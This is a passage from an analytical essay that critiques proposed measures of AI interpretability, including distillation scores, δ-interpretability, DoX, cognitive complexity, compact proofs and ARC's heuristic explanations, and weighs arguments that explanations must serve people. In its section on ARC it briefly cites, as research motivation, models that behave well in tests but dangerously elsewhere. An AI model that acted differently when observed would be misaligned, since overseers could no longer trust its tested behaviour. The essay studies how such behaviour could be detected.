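For deep networks, the researchers obtain a lower bound on entropy by treating the assignment of classes as a problem of colouring a map. They imagine *p* cells in a row and require neighbours to have different classes. The first cell can take any of *c* classes and each later one can take *c* − 1, so there are *c*(*c* − 1)^(*p*−1) possibilities. Extending this to all inputs and layers gives

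$$\underline{H}_Q = \left(\prod_{l=1}^{L-1} c\,(c-1)^{\left(\lfloor n_l/n_0 \rfloor - 1\right)n_0}\right) c\,(c-1)^{(n_L - 1)n_0}$$

where *L* is the number of layers, *n*_l is the number of neurons in layer *l*, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. With upper bars for upper bounds and lower bars for lower bounds, the guarantee is

$$\min\left(1, \frac{\underline{H}_A}{\bar{H}_B}\right) \le I_{A \leftarrow B} \le \min\left(1, \frac{\bar{H}_A}{\underline{H}_B}\right)$$

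The score is lowest when the observer is as simple as its architecture allows and the black box is as complex as its architecture allows. It is highest in the opposite case.

These limits can be too far apart to be useful. For example, suppose the observer and the black box are single-layer networks with two inputs and two classes, and the observer has three neurons while the black box has four. The observer then has between 1 and 7 cells, and the black box has between 1 and 11. The lower bound is 2/2¹¹, or about 0.001, and the upper bound is 1. Agarwal and colleagues also give an average estimate, based on *n*^(*n*₀) cells for a network with *n* neurons. This gives 16 cells for the black box, more than the maximum of 11, so it can only be a rough guide to how fast the number of cells grows.

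The lower bound on entropy has further problems. For a decision with two outcomes, such as approving a loan, *c* − 1 equals 1 and the expression reduces to 2^*L*, regardless of the number of neurons. The derivation also requires every layer to have more neurons than the network has inputs, but the deep piecewise-linear network in the experiments takes images with 784 pixels, and its widest layer has 512 neurons. Finally, the proof uses parameters chosen to create many cells, so a network trained on real data may have fewer than the bound implies.

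Even without these problems, the guarantee would apply only to a network's architecture. The bounds depend only on the numbers of inputs, classes, layers and neurons, so two hospitals that trained the same architecture on different patients' data would get the same bounds. The researchers concede that their theoretical estimates are "quite far" from their experimental ones, and they expect better counts of cells to close the gap.

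### The practical score and the experiments

Nobody can query a model without limit, and Agarwal and colleagues say that *B*'s entropy cannot be determined in practice. They therefore use what they call empirical interpretation. They record the predictions of *A* with its initial parameters, train *A* on *B*'s predictions, and record *A*'s predictions again. For each input, they take the gap between the highest probability *A* gives to any class and the probability it gives to *B*'s class. If *A* gives approval 0.6 and refusal 0.4, and *B* refuses, the gap is 0.2. If *A* also favours refusal, the gap is 0. The entropy before or after training is then

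$$H^{\text{emp}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2\left(\text{gap}_i\right)$$

As printed, this formula cannot measure how much *A* has learned. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the entropy is infinite if the models agree on even one input. The score also has the wrong sign. If training reduces the gap on an input from 0.5 to 0.25, *A* has moved closer to *B*, but the entropy rises from 1 to 2 and the score is (1 − 2)/1 = −1. If the gap instead grows from 0.25 to 0.5, the score is 0.5. The researchers' program presumably did something different, but nobody can tell what without the code.

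The 2020 proposal also mentions a more conventional formula, based on the entropy of whether the two models agree, but does not use it. That formula would have been flawed too, because entropy is the same for 10% agreement as for 90%. With ten classes, an untrained observer might agree with the black box on 10% of inputs by luck and on 90% after training, so very successful training would score 0.

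The paper presents most of its results as charts, and its text mainly describes which scores were higher or lower. One experiment used Stanford40, a set of 9,072 photographs of 40 human actions. Both models were copies of InceptionV3, a large image classifier, but the black box received whole photographs and the observer received only cropped ones. The score was higher when the crop contained the relevant objects, such as the person and the umbrella in "holding an umbrella", than when it came from a corner of the picture. Accuracy was about 70% for all three kinds of crop.

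Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that the measure conforms to human understanding. No people took part, and the boxes around the objects came from the dataset's annotations. The result suggests that the black box relied on those parts of the pictures. But the researchers are validating a measure meant to be independent of people by checking whether its results look sensible to people.

The other experiments used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and most also used Fashion-MNIST, its equivalent for clothing. Each dataset has 60,000 training images, 10,000 test images and ten classes. In one experiment, the black box was MiniVGGNet, an image classifier, and the observers were ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. An ensemble of an SVM, a logistic regression and a decision tree scored higher than more complex ensembles on both datasets.

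In another experiment, the researchers used a single-layer black box with 512 neurons and varied the observer from 8 neurons to 6,144. They report "double ascent", in which the score rises, falls and rises again as the observer grows. They welcome this result because the errors of modern networks often follow the reverse pattern. But under their definition of complete interpretation, adding neurons to the observer can never lower the score, which stays at 1 once the observer has as many neurons as the black box. The practical score seems to reflect how well a particular observer trains on a particular dataset, which the theoretical score leaves out.

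The researchers also tested how much data the observer needs. The black box had four layers, with 512, 256, 128 and 64 neurons, and the observers were a single-layer network, a decision tree and an SVM. As the training data grew from 1% to 100% of the dataset, the scores stabilized and varied less across three repeated runs. Agarwal and colleagues argue that more queries remove the bias from the choice of dataset. But all the queries came from one dataset, and a stable score on handwritten digits doesn't show what the score would be on other images.

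The paper's own results suggest that the score could be quite different from the share of the decision boundary that the observer matches. The decision tree scored lower on MNIST than on Fashion-MNIST, even though it did better on MNIST by ordinary standards. The paper treats this as evidence that interpretability is separate from accuracy, but it calls the ordinary standard "fidelity" in one sentence and "accuracy" in the next. If it means fidelity, the tree scored lower where it matched the network more often, which is hard to reconcile with reading the score as that share.

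### What happens to the bias

Scoring models with a single published observer, dataset and training procedure would be better than asking a panel which model seems clearer. No examiner's taste could influence a particular model's score, and anyone could repeat the calculation. But someone at the regulator would have to choose the observer, and that choice can determine which model scores better.

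A bank might choose between two networks for screening applicants. The first adds up an applicant's debts and missed payments and refuses anyone whose total is too high. The second sets a separate limit on each and refuses anyone who exceeds either. A linear model can imitate the first network exactly, while a tree has to approximate its sloping border with many small steps. The second network can be imitated by a tree with two threshold checks, but not by a linear model. If the data and the observer's capacity were limited, a regulator would probably find the first network more interpretable with a linear observer and the second more interpretable with a tree.

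Agarwal and colleagues reply that using an ensemble as the observer removes the bias of choosing one model. An ensemble may reduce dependence on any single type of model, but somebody still has to choose its members, and their MiniVGGNet experiment gave different scores for different ensembles. The way the observer is trained also matters. When they compared optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters during training, two of them (RMSProp and Adam) gave more stable and better results than the rest. In *Towards understanding knowledge*, a theoretical analysis of distillation, Phuong and Lampert (2019) likewise found that success depends on three factors, none of which is a property of the black box alone: how well separated the classes are in the data, how the optimiser behaves and how much training data there is.

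The theoretical score avoids reversed rankings because dividing the same *H*_A by each black box's entropy always gives the one with fewer cells the higher ratio. But a powerful enough observer can erase the difference in scores. With a twenty-cell observer, a three-question scorecard and a ten-cell neural network would both score 1, although a loan officer could follow only the scorecard. Any network also scores 1 when the observer is another network of equal entropy, so a model that no person can follow can get a perfect score.

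Agarwal and colleagues set out to separate interpretability from human understanding, so they would not regard this as a mistake, but it is a serious limitation for the policymakers they want to help. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* points out that clinicians have to explain their diagnoses to patients, colleagues and regulators. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019), which the 2020 preprint cites, treats accuracy in describing a model and relevance to a human audience as separate requirements. The distillation score addresses only the first, and not very directly.

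A model that is easy to follow can also score badly. A loan officer could trace any single decision through Lipton's tree of twenty questions, but the tree has a million end points and would score practically zero relative to an observer with a thousand cells.

The preprint also gives policymakers little guidance on using the measure. It doesn't recommend a standard observer or say what score would be good enough for a court or a hospital. Its datasets contain digits, clothes and everyday actions, but nothing from law or medicine. None of its experiments uses the same observer to compare two rival black boxes for the same task, which is the comparison it says policymakers need.

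A regulator could keep part of the idea by fixing the observer as, for example, a decision tree with at most five questions, because loan officers can read one. The measure would then depend on human understanding again, but through a rule that everyone could inspect. It would also no longer need the elaborate entropies. *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (2021) uses the share of inputs on which the observer's output is close enough to the other system's. By that definition, the bank's tree would score 0.92, the same as its fidelity.

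## Other definitions and scores that need no participants

Other researchers used a model in place of a human reader before Agarwal and colleagues did, and distillation is only one way to measure interpretability without recruiting participants. Researchers have also computed how well a text answers basic questions, how much a learner would have to keep in mind, and how short a proof about a model can be. These measures exclude people to very different extents, and each still requires someone to make a choice that can change the result.

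### An observer that makes fewer mistakes

Three years before the distillation proposal, Dhurandhar and three colleagues at IBM Research defined δ-interpretability in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*. They start with an observer model *M* that already does some task. A procedure gives the observer some information *I*, which turns it into *M*(*I*), and the researchers compare its expected error *e* before and after. The procedure is δ-interpretable if

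$$e(M(I)) \le \delta \cdot e(M)$$

The smallest δ that satisfies this is the new error divided by the old one, so lower values are better and 1 means no improvement.

The observer can be a person, a linear model, a decision tree or something with superhuman abilities, but it must be able to use the information. Information about how two features interact is useless to a linear model, which can only give each feature a weight. Dhurandhar and colleagues require better performance because people who ask for an interpretation expect it to be relevant to the task. Without that requirement, they argue, anything could count as an explanation of anything else.

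The paper's main example comes from a 2010 study that predicted people's medical costs from insurance claims. The claims used about 15,000 diagnosis codes. A complex model grouped these into 264 clusters, while the observer, a linear model, used only 32 broader groups. The observer's average error was 103.64% of average spending. A selection procedure then added 19 of the 264 clusters to the observer's inputs, and the error fell to 95.83%. Dividing the new error by the original gives a δ of about 0.925.

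With those 19 clusters, the observer was slightly more accurate than the complex model, whose error was 96.52%. This is useful to anyone predicting costs, but it reveals little about how the complex model works. The procedure chose clusters for their statistical significance and for how many types of spending they helped to predict, apparently without using the complex model's predictions. The definition allows this because the information can come from any source.

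Only one of the paper's cases has a human observer. The researchers built a list of at most four rules from data on 8,926 semiconductor wafers and showed it to an engineer at the factory. He worked out that some gas flows were faulty and fixed them, and the share of wafers within specification rose from 80% to 81%. Failures fell from 20% to 19%, so δ is 0.95. The case involved one engineer, and nobody checked what he would have found without the rules. δ also depends on the initial failure rate. A one-point rise from 98% to 99% would halve the failures and give a δ of 0.5.

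A weak observer makes δ look good for the same reason. Suppose an analyst at the bank uses the same explanation to help two observers predict who will repay, and both end up with an error of 10%. If one started at 40% and the other at 12%, δ is 0.25 for the first and 0.83 for the second. The paper's lowest values, 0.24 and 0.1, come from comparisons with typical examples and features picked at random, which are easy to beat. Dhurandhar and colleagues claim only that δ can rank procedures for a given observer and a given set of inputs.

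Unlike the distillation score, δ can't be calculated without the correct answers to the task. A bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it could calculate the errors only for the people it approved. Even with complete records, a faithful explanation of a bad model can get a poor δ. If the bank's network refuses people by postcode, and postcodes are a poor guide to repayment, an observer that learns this rule will probably make more mistakes than before. Its δ will then be above 1, even though the explanation was accurate and easy to understand.

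Dhurandhar and colleagues add a second number, γ, for robustness. It is the rise in the observer's error on altered inputs after the observer receives the information, divided by the rise before. If altering the inputs raises the error from 20% to 30% before and from 12% to 17% after, γ is 5/10, or 0.5. In three of the paper's five cases, the researchers had no such test, so they used the original inputs as the altered ones and reported a γ of 0, the score a perfectly robust procedure would get.

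The definition does not mention people, but applying it can involve them. For users who do not act on an explanation, the researchers suggest measuring satisfaction or confidence in the model, which Herman warned against. They also suggest observers that use at most seven pieces of information, to resemble human memory. A δ from such an observer would be a prediction about people that an experiment could disprove.

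### Scores modelled on readers and learners

Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, score the text that accompanies a system. They draw on the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who held that explaining something means answering questions about it with the intention of producing understanding. Their Degree of Explainability (DoX) estimates how well a text could answer basic questions, such as why, how and when, about a list of topics.

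Somebody first has to choose the topics. For the bank, these might be "debts" and "refusal". A program combines each topic with each type of question and splits the text into short clauses. A language model then converts the questions and clauses into lists of numbers, and the program uses the similarity between two lists as a measure of how relevant a clause is to a question. After removing near-duplicates, it adds up the relevance of the clauses. If *P*(*q*, *a*) is the total for question type *q* and topic *a*, and there are |*Q*| question types and |*A*| topics, the final score is

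$$\text{average DoX} = \frac{1}{|Q|\,|A|}\sum_{q \in Q}\sum_{a \in A} P(q,a)$$

In one example, the topics are heart, stroke, vessel, disease, angina and symptom. A sentence about getting an article into a prestigious journal scores 0, while a sentence stating that angina happens when part of the heart lacks oxygen scores 0.29. It scores highest on questions about causes, with 0.57 for "why", and scores 0 for "who" and "when".

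Sovrano and Vitali tested the score on a credit approval system and a heart disease predictor. Removing the explanations from the credit system's page reduced its score from 1.52 to 0.46, and the heart predictor's score fell by a similar amount. They also used two earlier user studies, with 103 and 89 participants, in which some people saw only the basic page and others could also consult more than 50 web pages on the subject. The second group did better on quiz questions that the basic page did not answer. The extra pages raised DoX from 1.19 to 18.75 for the credit system and from 0.21 to 21.59 for the heart predictor.

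This is weak support for the score. Sovrano and Vitali took the topics from the quiz, so adding pages with the answers would almost certainly raise both DoX and the quiz results. A harder test would compare texts that all contain the answers but differ in clarity. The heart study presented the same extra pages in three ways, one of them a document of more than 50 pages, and DoX was identical for all three. Sovrano and Vitali accept that systems with equal scores can differ in how well they work for users, and that DoX cannot fully replace user studies.

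DoX also doesn't measure whether the text is true. The sentence "the network refused you because of your debts" gets the same score whether the network used debts or postcodes. Sovrano and Vitali acknowledge this and want a separate check of correctness. The score is a sum with no upper limit, so a company could raise it by adding more relevant pages, whereas Rosenfeld's measures would penalise a longer explanation.

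Sovrano and Vitali call DoX "objective" because the same text and settings always give the same result. But with a different language model, the credit page scored 0.86 instead of 1.52, so a legal minimum would be meaningless unless the law also specified the model. They hope DoX can help check compliance with the law, but leave the choice of a minimum to future work. They give every type of question equal weight, although they cite research suggesting that people care most about "why" questions.

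Lalor and Guo (2022), in *Measuring algorithmic interpretability*, model a person trying to learn an algorithm. They use cognitive load theory, a psychological account of learning in which people can keep only a few things in mind at once but can treat a familiar combination as one. For example, someone who knows how to take an average doesn't have to think about adding and dividing separately.

Their method draws the algorithm as a flow chart and replaces any part that the intended users already know with a single step. The load of each remaining step *n* is 1 for the step itself, plus the number of earlier steps that feed directly into it, plus the number of conditions that apply to it. The cognitive complexity score adds these up:

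$$\text{complexity} = \sum_{n} e^{\,\text{load}(n)}$$

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and a higher score means that the algorithm is harder to understand.

Suppose a program calculates a shop's revenue by multiplying the price of each item by the quantity sold and adding the results. For a user who treats these as separate steps, the multiplication has a load of 1 and the addition a load of 2, so the score is *e* + *e*², or about 10.1. A user who has studied vectors will recognise the whole calculation as a dot product, so her score is *e*. If the program counts only items priced above $10, both users also have to remember that condition, and their scores rise to about 27.5 and 7.4.

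Lalor and Guo also scored two programs that predict ratings, such as film ratings. The simpler one adjusts the average rating for how generous the viewer usually is and how popular the film is. It scored 172 both for users with high school mathematics and for users with university mathematics. The other program finds viewers with similar tastes and averages their ratings. It scored 360 for the high school group and 259 for the university group. The simpler program's lower scores are consistent with the common view that it is easier to understand. No users took part, and Lalor and Guo instead used exam syllabuses to decide what each group would know.

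The theory doesn't determine how fast the score should grow with load, and Lalor and Guo say that other formulas could replace theirs. The ranking of the two rating programs would stay the same under any constant rate of growth, but some other rankings depend on the rate. Ten unrelated steps score 10*e*, or about 27, and one step with a load of 3 scores *e*³, or about 20. If the score quadrupled with each unit of load, the ten steps would score 40 and the single step 64.

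The method has a more serious problem with neural networks. It ignores how many times a loop repeats, because a person only has to understand the repeated step once. That makes sense for the revenue program. But the code that runs a simple network mostly repeats multiplications, additions and comparisons with zero, so a network with ten neurons and one with ten million could seemingly get the same score. The parameters, which are the part people can't understand, would not affect the score. Lalor and Guo expect their method to show how much harder deep networks are to understand than simpler algorithms, but they do not score a deep network.

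They also suggest that regulators could set a maximum score for algorithms that decide on loans, calculated for people with a high school education. They don't propose a figure, and nobody knows what score such people could cope with without a trial to test it.

### Proofs and estimates that nobody has to read

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a network's parameters what algorithm it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this kind of analysis to prove that a model's accuracy is at least a certain figure. They measured a proof's length by roughly how much arithmetic it requires, and its tightness by dividing the guaranteed accuracy by the true accuracy. Running the model on every possible input gives a perfectly tight but extremely long proof, while stating that its accuracy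 is at least zero takes no work but is uninformative. A proof that is both short and tight has to use some knowledge of how the model works.

The researchers trained 151 small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average the models were right 99.92% of the time. The researchers found that the models give much more weight to larger numbers and then copy the number with the most weight.

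Checking all 16.8 million possible inputs took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A proof that used part of the analysis needed about 2²⁵, or about four million times fewer, and still guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3%. One that used more of the analysis needed only about 2²¹, but its guarantee fell to 70.2%. A proof must assume that anything it doesn't explain lowers accuracy as much as possible, and these worst cases can compound through the model. The guarantee also depended on the accuracy of the analysis. When the researchers left one refinement out of the shortest of these proofs, it took about the same amount of arithmetic but guaranteed only 34.9%.

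To check that short proofs reflect understanding, they calculated how much of each model's behaviour a proof left unexplained, and found that shorter proofs generally left less unexplained. But this is also a computed quantity, and they did not test whether reading the shorter proofs helped anyone understand the models better.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity. A computer can do the grading, and nobody has to find the explanation clear. In the experiment, people had worked out the explanations, so they could read them. But the same test would accept a computer-generated explanation that no person could follow, as long as it made the proof shorter or tighter.

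Someone still has to decide what to prove, for which inputs, and how much tightness to give up for a shorter proof. Deciding what to prove is easy when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but a bank would have to formally define a correct loan decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued in their discussion of incompleteness that organisations often can't do this.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that supported this work, doubts that proofs will ever be practical for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* attributes the problem to having to account for every possible interaction between a network's parts, including those that don't matter. ARC's alternative, a heuristic explanation, starts from the assumption that the parts are unrelated until someone points out a pattern. For example, nobody has proved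 that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but a tenth is the best estimate unless someone finds a pattern that changes it.

ARC measures the quality of such an explanation in bits. It adds the surprise of the explanation itself, which is roughly how many arbitrary details it has to specify, to the surprise that remains once we have the explanation. ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations.

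| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so knowing that the circuit ends in one makes the result much less surprising. The complete explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the top half, so one of the OR gate's two inputs is always TRUE, which is enough to make its output TRUE.

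The scoring depends on what we would have expected beforehand. ARC counts noticing the OR gate as 1 bit because it treats AND as equally likely. If nine in ten such circuits ended in an OR gate, noticing it would count as about 0.15 bits.

ARC says it wants mathematical explanations instead of ones in ordinary language, and an explanation can have a low total even if nobody can follow it. If a network has memorised a set of facts, even a lookup table with a billion rows counts as a good explanation unless another explanation has a lower total. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues that a formal definition turns finding explanations into a well-posed search problem. ARC hopes a program could do the search by adjusting an explanation until the total stops falling.

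In a later post, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher describes his own view of its work on mechanistic estimates, which predict a network's behaviour from its parameters without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. He illustrates the idea by scoring each whole number up to 2³⁰ as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise, then estimating the average score. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers, and 520 score +1 while 480 score −1, for a sum of 40. With ordinary sampling, we divide the sum by 1,000 and estimate an average of 0.04. With a mechanistic estimate, we assume that the unchecked numbers balance out, so we divide by 2³⁰ and get almost exactly zero.

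The caution is meant for models that behave well in tests but dangerously elsewhere. ARC's best result so far is a method that estimates the average output of simple networks more efficiently than sampling, but its accuracy is averaged over networks with random parameters. Trained networks have structure that such a method may miss, and the researcher writes that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of using that structure to improve an estimate. He also admits ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

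Even if the method worked, it would measure behaviour, not interpretability. A regulator might learn how often a loan model makes some serious error without anyone being able to explain why. That could be enough for some decisions, but it would not help an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her.

### Comparing the model's inferences with the user's

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* is equally mathematical, but its definition compares the model's inferences with the user's. If *m* is the model, *h* the user's reasoning and *τ* the translation into her terms, the condition for every input *x* is

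$$h(\tau(x)) = \tau(m(x))$$

The researchers call this inference equivariance. In the bank example, *τ* might translate an applicant's figures into "heavily indebted". If the loan officer would refuse a heavily indebted applicant and the network refuses this one, the two routes agree. Networks can meet the definition to different degrees, since the routes might agree for some applicants and not for others.

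Checking every input is usually impossible. Even a 10-by-10-pixel black-and-white picture has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. The researchers therefore propose models that first reduce the input to a few concepts, such as a digit's value and colour, and then decide from those alone. Ten yes-or-no concepts leave only 1,024 combinations to check, provided the concepts preserve everything relevant to the decision.

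Agreement between the two routes can still mislead. In the researchers' example, the model's concepts for "zero" and "one" have swapped meanings, yet both routes reach the same conclusion about whether a number is even. The researchers conclude that someone has to match the model's concepts to the user's separately. A formula can represent the loan officer's reasoning, but someone still has to find out from her what that reasoning is, because any function would count as interpretable if *τ* and *h* could be chosen freely.

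The table compares this definition with the others.

| Measure | What replaces the person | What someone has to choose | Must a person be able to follow the result? | Separation from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ-interpretability | An observer model that performs the task | The observer, the inputs and the measure of error | Only if the observer is a person | No person in the definition |
| Degree of Explainability | A language model that matches clauses to questions | The topics, question types and language model | The text is in ordinary language, but nobody tests its clarity | No participants during scoring |
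| Cognitive complexity | A list of operations that the users know | The list and how fast the score grows | Yes, the score predicts how hard this will be | No trials with people, but still a stand-in for human understanding |
| Compact proofs | A program that checks a proof | The property, the inputs and the balance of length and tightness | No | No person in the definition |
| ARC's surprise accounting | A count of bits | What to expect before seeing any explanation | No | No person in the definition |
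| ARC's mechanistic estimates | A program that predicts behaviour from parameters | The behaviour and the inputs | No | No person in the method, but it does not measure interpretability |
| Inference equivariance | Nothing, because a function represents the user | The user and the translation | The user must reach the same conclusions as the model | None |

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* cites Murphy (2023) for the claim that no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will. The paper does not refute this, since it concedes that its own definition is not universal. The table gives the claim some support, because none of these measures produces a number until someone has filled in the third column, but it can't show that nobody will ever find a universal definition.

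The choices involved in defining an interpretability measure can change its rankings. A different observer model can reverse the distillation score's ranking of two networks, and a different rate of growth can reverse the ranking of two algorithms by cognitive complexity. Computational complexity, which Lalor and Guo compare with their score, is more stable. It describes how an algorithm's demands for time and memory grow with the size of its input. A new computer runs the algorithm faster than an old one, but the complexity is the same on both, so computer scientists never had to agree on a standard machine.

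## The argument that explanations must serve people

Some critics reject definitions of interpretability that leave out human understanding. They think an explanation is always for someone, so interpretability can't be independent of the reader the way an algorithm's computational complexity is. Most definitions of interpretability do include human understanding, but a common definition can still be a bad one, so the critics need a better argument than common usage.

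### What "explain" means

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, complained that most researchers relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. He proposed starting from how people explain things to each other. In slides for a talk on the subject, he describes a patient with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. Her doctor could blame three separate causes: stopping exercise (80% likely), mononucleosis (50%) and a stomach virus (50%). Or the doctor could blame pregnancy (15%), which would account for all three symptoms.

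If the three causes are independent, the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%, so they are the more likely explanation. But people tend to prefer simple explanations to likely ones, according to research by Miller and colleagues summarised in *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Silva, Freitas and Handschuh, 2019). People also like explanations that cover more events and fit what they already believe, and they care more about a cause's relevance than its probability.

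Herman could use the same findings as a list of the biases she warned about. They show what people accept as an explanation, which is useful to anyone who has to write one. But they don't show that a measure of interpretability must include people, because that conclusion requires a claim about what an explanation is.

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) contrasts two kinds of theory. In a non-pragmatic theory, an explanation is the correct answer to a question, even if the person who asked, such as a child, can't follow it. In a pragmatic theory, an explanation is a good answer for someone to give to a particular audience. The paper argues for pragmatic theories in AI, on the grounds that there is no point in explanations users don't understand, but it calls for a version in which quality is not just a matter of opinion.

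Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, regard an explanation as an act of communication that helps an audience understand something, and understanding as the ability to draw the inferences that some purpose requires. A person may understand a fridge well enough to keep food fresh but not well enough to repair it. On their definition, a model is explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw the relevant inferences. They argue that we cannot call one system more explainable than another in any well-defined sense until we specify the audience and the purpose.

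The argument's best example is a program that predicts traffic jams at a junction from camera images. Suppose we discover that it uses one simple rule: more activity in a certain group of pixels makes a jam more likely. If those pixels show the turn-off onto a main road to the junction, we can see why the rule works and guess that roadworks might make it less reliable. If they are scattered across several cameras, we have learned almost nothing. If they show a car park in another part of the city, we know which place the program uses to predict jams but not why activity there is connected to them.

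The rule is equally simple in all three cases. Rosenfeld's count of rules would be the same, and an observer model that received the pixels could presumably learn the rule just as easily each time. These measures would show how far someone can compress the program's behaviour, which may be worth knowing, but a traffic engineer would understand the program in only one case.

One objection to a pragmatic definition is that anything could count as a good explanation for some purpose. Nyrup and Robinson largely accept this. They imagine the relatives of a coma patient asking why an AI system predicts that he will not recover. If the relatives believe in astrology, and the only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about his illness, then an astrological account is a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson answer that accuracy is nearly always among the purposes too, and that it is better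 to argue openly about which purposes matter than to hide the argument inside a definition. That answer is reasonable for a conversation between doctors and relatives, but it works less well for a measure, because an astrological explanation would score well unless the measure's designers included accuracy among the purposes.

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that the purpose of explaining a model is to make it understandable to the people with a stake in it, and that researchers have no clear goal until they work out what understanding is. He takes a pragmatic approach to understanding but rejects pragmatic theories of explanation, because he thinks they lack any objectivity. He also thinks people can gain understanding from something partly inaccurate. A subway map distorts the distances between stations, but it helps passengers as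 long as it shows the right lines, stations and interchanges.

Defenders of a human-free definition can reply that scientists often redefine ordinary words. In physics, someone who stands still holding a heavy suitcase does no work on it, and people accept this as a technical meaning of "work". Defenders can also cite Hempel and Salmon, who developed early philosophical theories of scientific explanation, as a precedent for leaving out the audience. Páez recounts that they treated understanding as a psychological by-product that such a theory could ignore. Nyrup and Robinson's definition doesn't explicitly require a human audience either. Dhurandhar and colleagues' δ-interpretability nearly fits that definition if the observer model counts as the audience and its task as the purpose.

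This reply works for researchers, who can look up the definition, but not for policymakers, who Agarwal and colleagues intend to receive the number. An official who reads that a model is 90% interpretable will assume that people can understand most of it. Calling the score "distillability" would remove the confusion, but somebody would have to explain why the official should care about it. Hempel's account of explanation offers little support here, because it requires explanations to be true, and the theoretical distillation score doesn't measure whether the observer reproduces the model's decisions.

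### What people want explanations for

A second argument for keeping people in the measure is based on what they use explanations for, not on the meaning of any word. A refused loan applicant may want to contest the decision, and an engineer may want to correct a fault. A loan officer has to decide whether to follow the network's advice, and a regulator has to oversee the bank. On this view, a measure should record whether explanations help people do these things.

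Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, argue that intelligibility has no value in itself. Someone who can achieve all her goals with a black box has no obvious reason to ask for anything else. Nyrup and Robinson describe clinicians in nearly this position, who used a hospital tool for detecting sepsis. They did not want the tool to explain what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment would be the same regardless. But they did want to know what data the model used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support.

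In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to evaluating research. They propose judging interpretability work by whether it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability research. They grade the work on how precisely it describes the action it supports and how well it tests the results. A paper that ends by suggesting its findings "could inform safety research" scores poorly on both. Methods for editing a model's behaviour score well when researchers have specified exactly what to change and shown that the change works.

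Their proposed measures depend on who uses a finding. If engineers use it to change a model, Orgad and colleagues would compare the result with what simpler methods achieve, such as rewording the instructions or training the model further. This is a demanding test, because on AxBench, a benchmark they cite, the simpler methods often beat interpretability methods at steering language models. They would also intervene on the components that the explanation identifies, to see whether the predicted change occurs and unrelated behaviour stays the same.

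If doctors or loan officers use the explanation, the most direct measure is whether they make better or faster decisions, which usually has to be tested with human participants. For regulators, Orgad and colleagues would ask whether a method makes audits and other oversight feasible, lowers their cost, and produces results that people without technical training can follow.

However, a tool may act on an explanation for people's benefit even if nobody reads it. Suppose the bank installs a program that monitors the network's internal activity for patterns that usually precede a mistake. When it finds one, it sends the application to an officer, who decides the case from the applicant's file. Wrongful refusals fall, although nobody has read an explanation of the network. Orgad and colleagues list similar uses, such as passing a question to another system when a model's internal activity suggests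 its answer will be wrong. They define actions as human decisions, so an automatic switch like this qualifies as an action only if we count the engineers' decision to install it.

The example shows that an explanation can be useful without a human reader, but not that a definition of interpretability that leaves out human understanding measures this usefulness. The bank would judge its program by how many wrongful refusals it prevents, and nobody has shown that networks with a higher distillation score are easier to monitor. The program also wouldn't help an applicant contest a refusal, since she has to understand the reasons before she can dispute them. Even if she had software to argue on her behalf, someone at the bank or in a court would need to follow the argument.

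A better objection to the argument from purpose is that an explanation can help people succeed while being false. The imaginary system that highlights punctuation whenever it is wrong would pass a test based on users' decisions. Orgad and colleagues guard against this when engineers are changing a model, because the test of interventions is a test of fidelity. Their criteria for doctors and other users are weaker, covering performance, understandability and stability. Orgad and colleagues note that researchers often measure understandability for non-experts with plausibility scores, which Jin and colleagues consider harmful.

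### Who the explanation is for

If a measure should track people's purposes, and those purposes differ, it is not obvious that a model can have a single score. Zhou and Danks divide people into engineers, users and "affectees", people whom a system affects but who don't operate it. They group people by their goals rather than their job titles, so one person can belong to several groups.

The refused applicant is an affectee. She can change, at most, what goes into the system, so she needs to know which changes would have altered the result. It might be enough to learn that the network would have approved her with two fewer missed payments. She does not need to know how the network computes its result. In Zhou and Danks's example, someone can know that a system computes *x*² − *y*² without knowing whether it squares both numbers and subtracts, or multiplies *x* + *y* by *x* − *y*.

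A loan officer is a user, and needs to know what the system is for and when it works. For example, the officer needs to know whether the network's output represents the chance of repayment and whether its developers tested it on self-employed applicants. Zhou and Danks expect much of this information to come from design documents. The answers may not be in the network's parameters, so a measure that looks only at the network could miss them.

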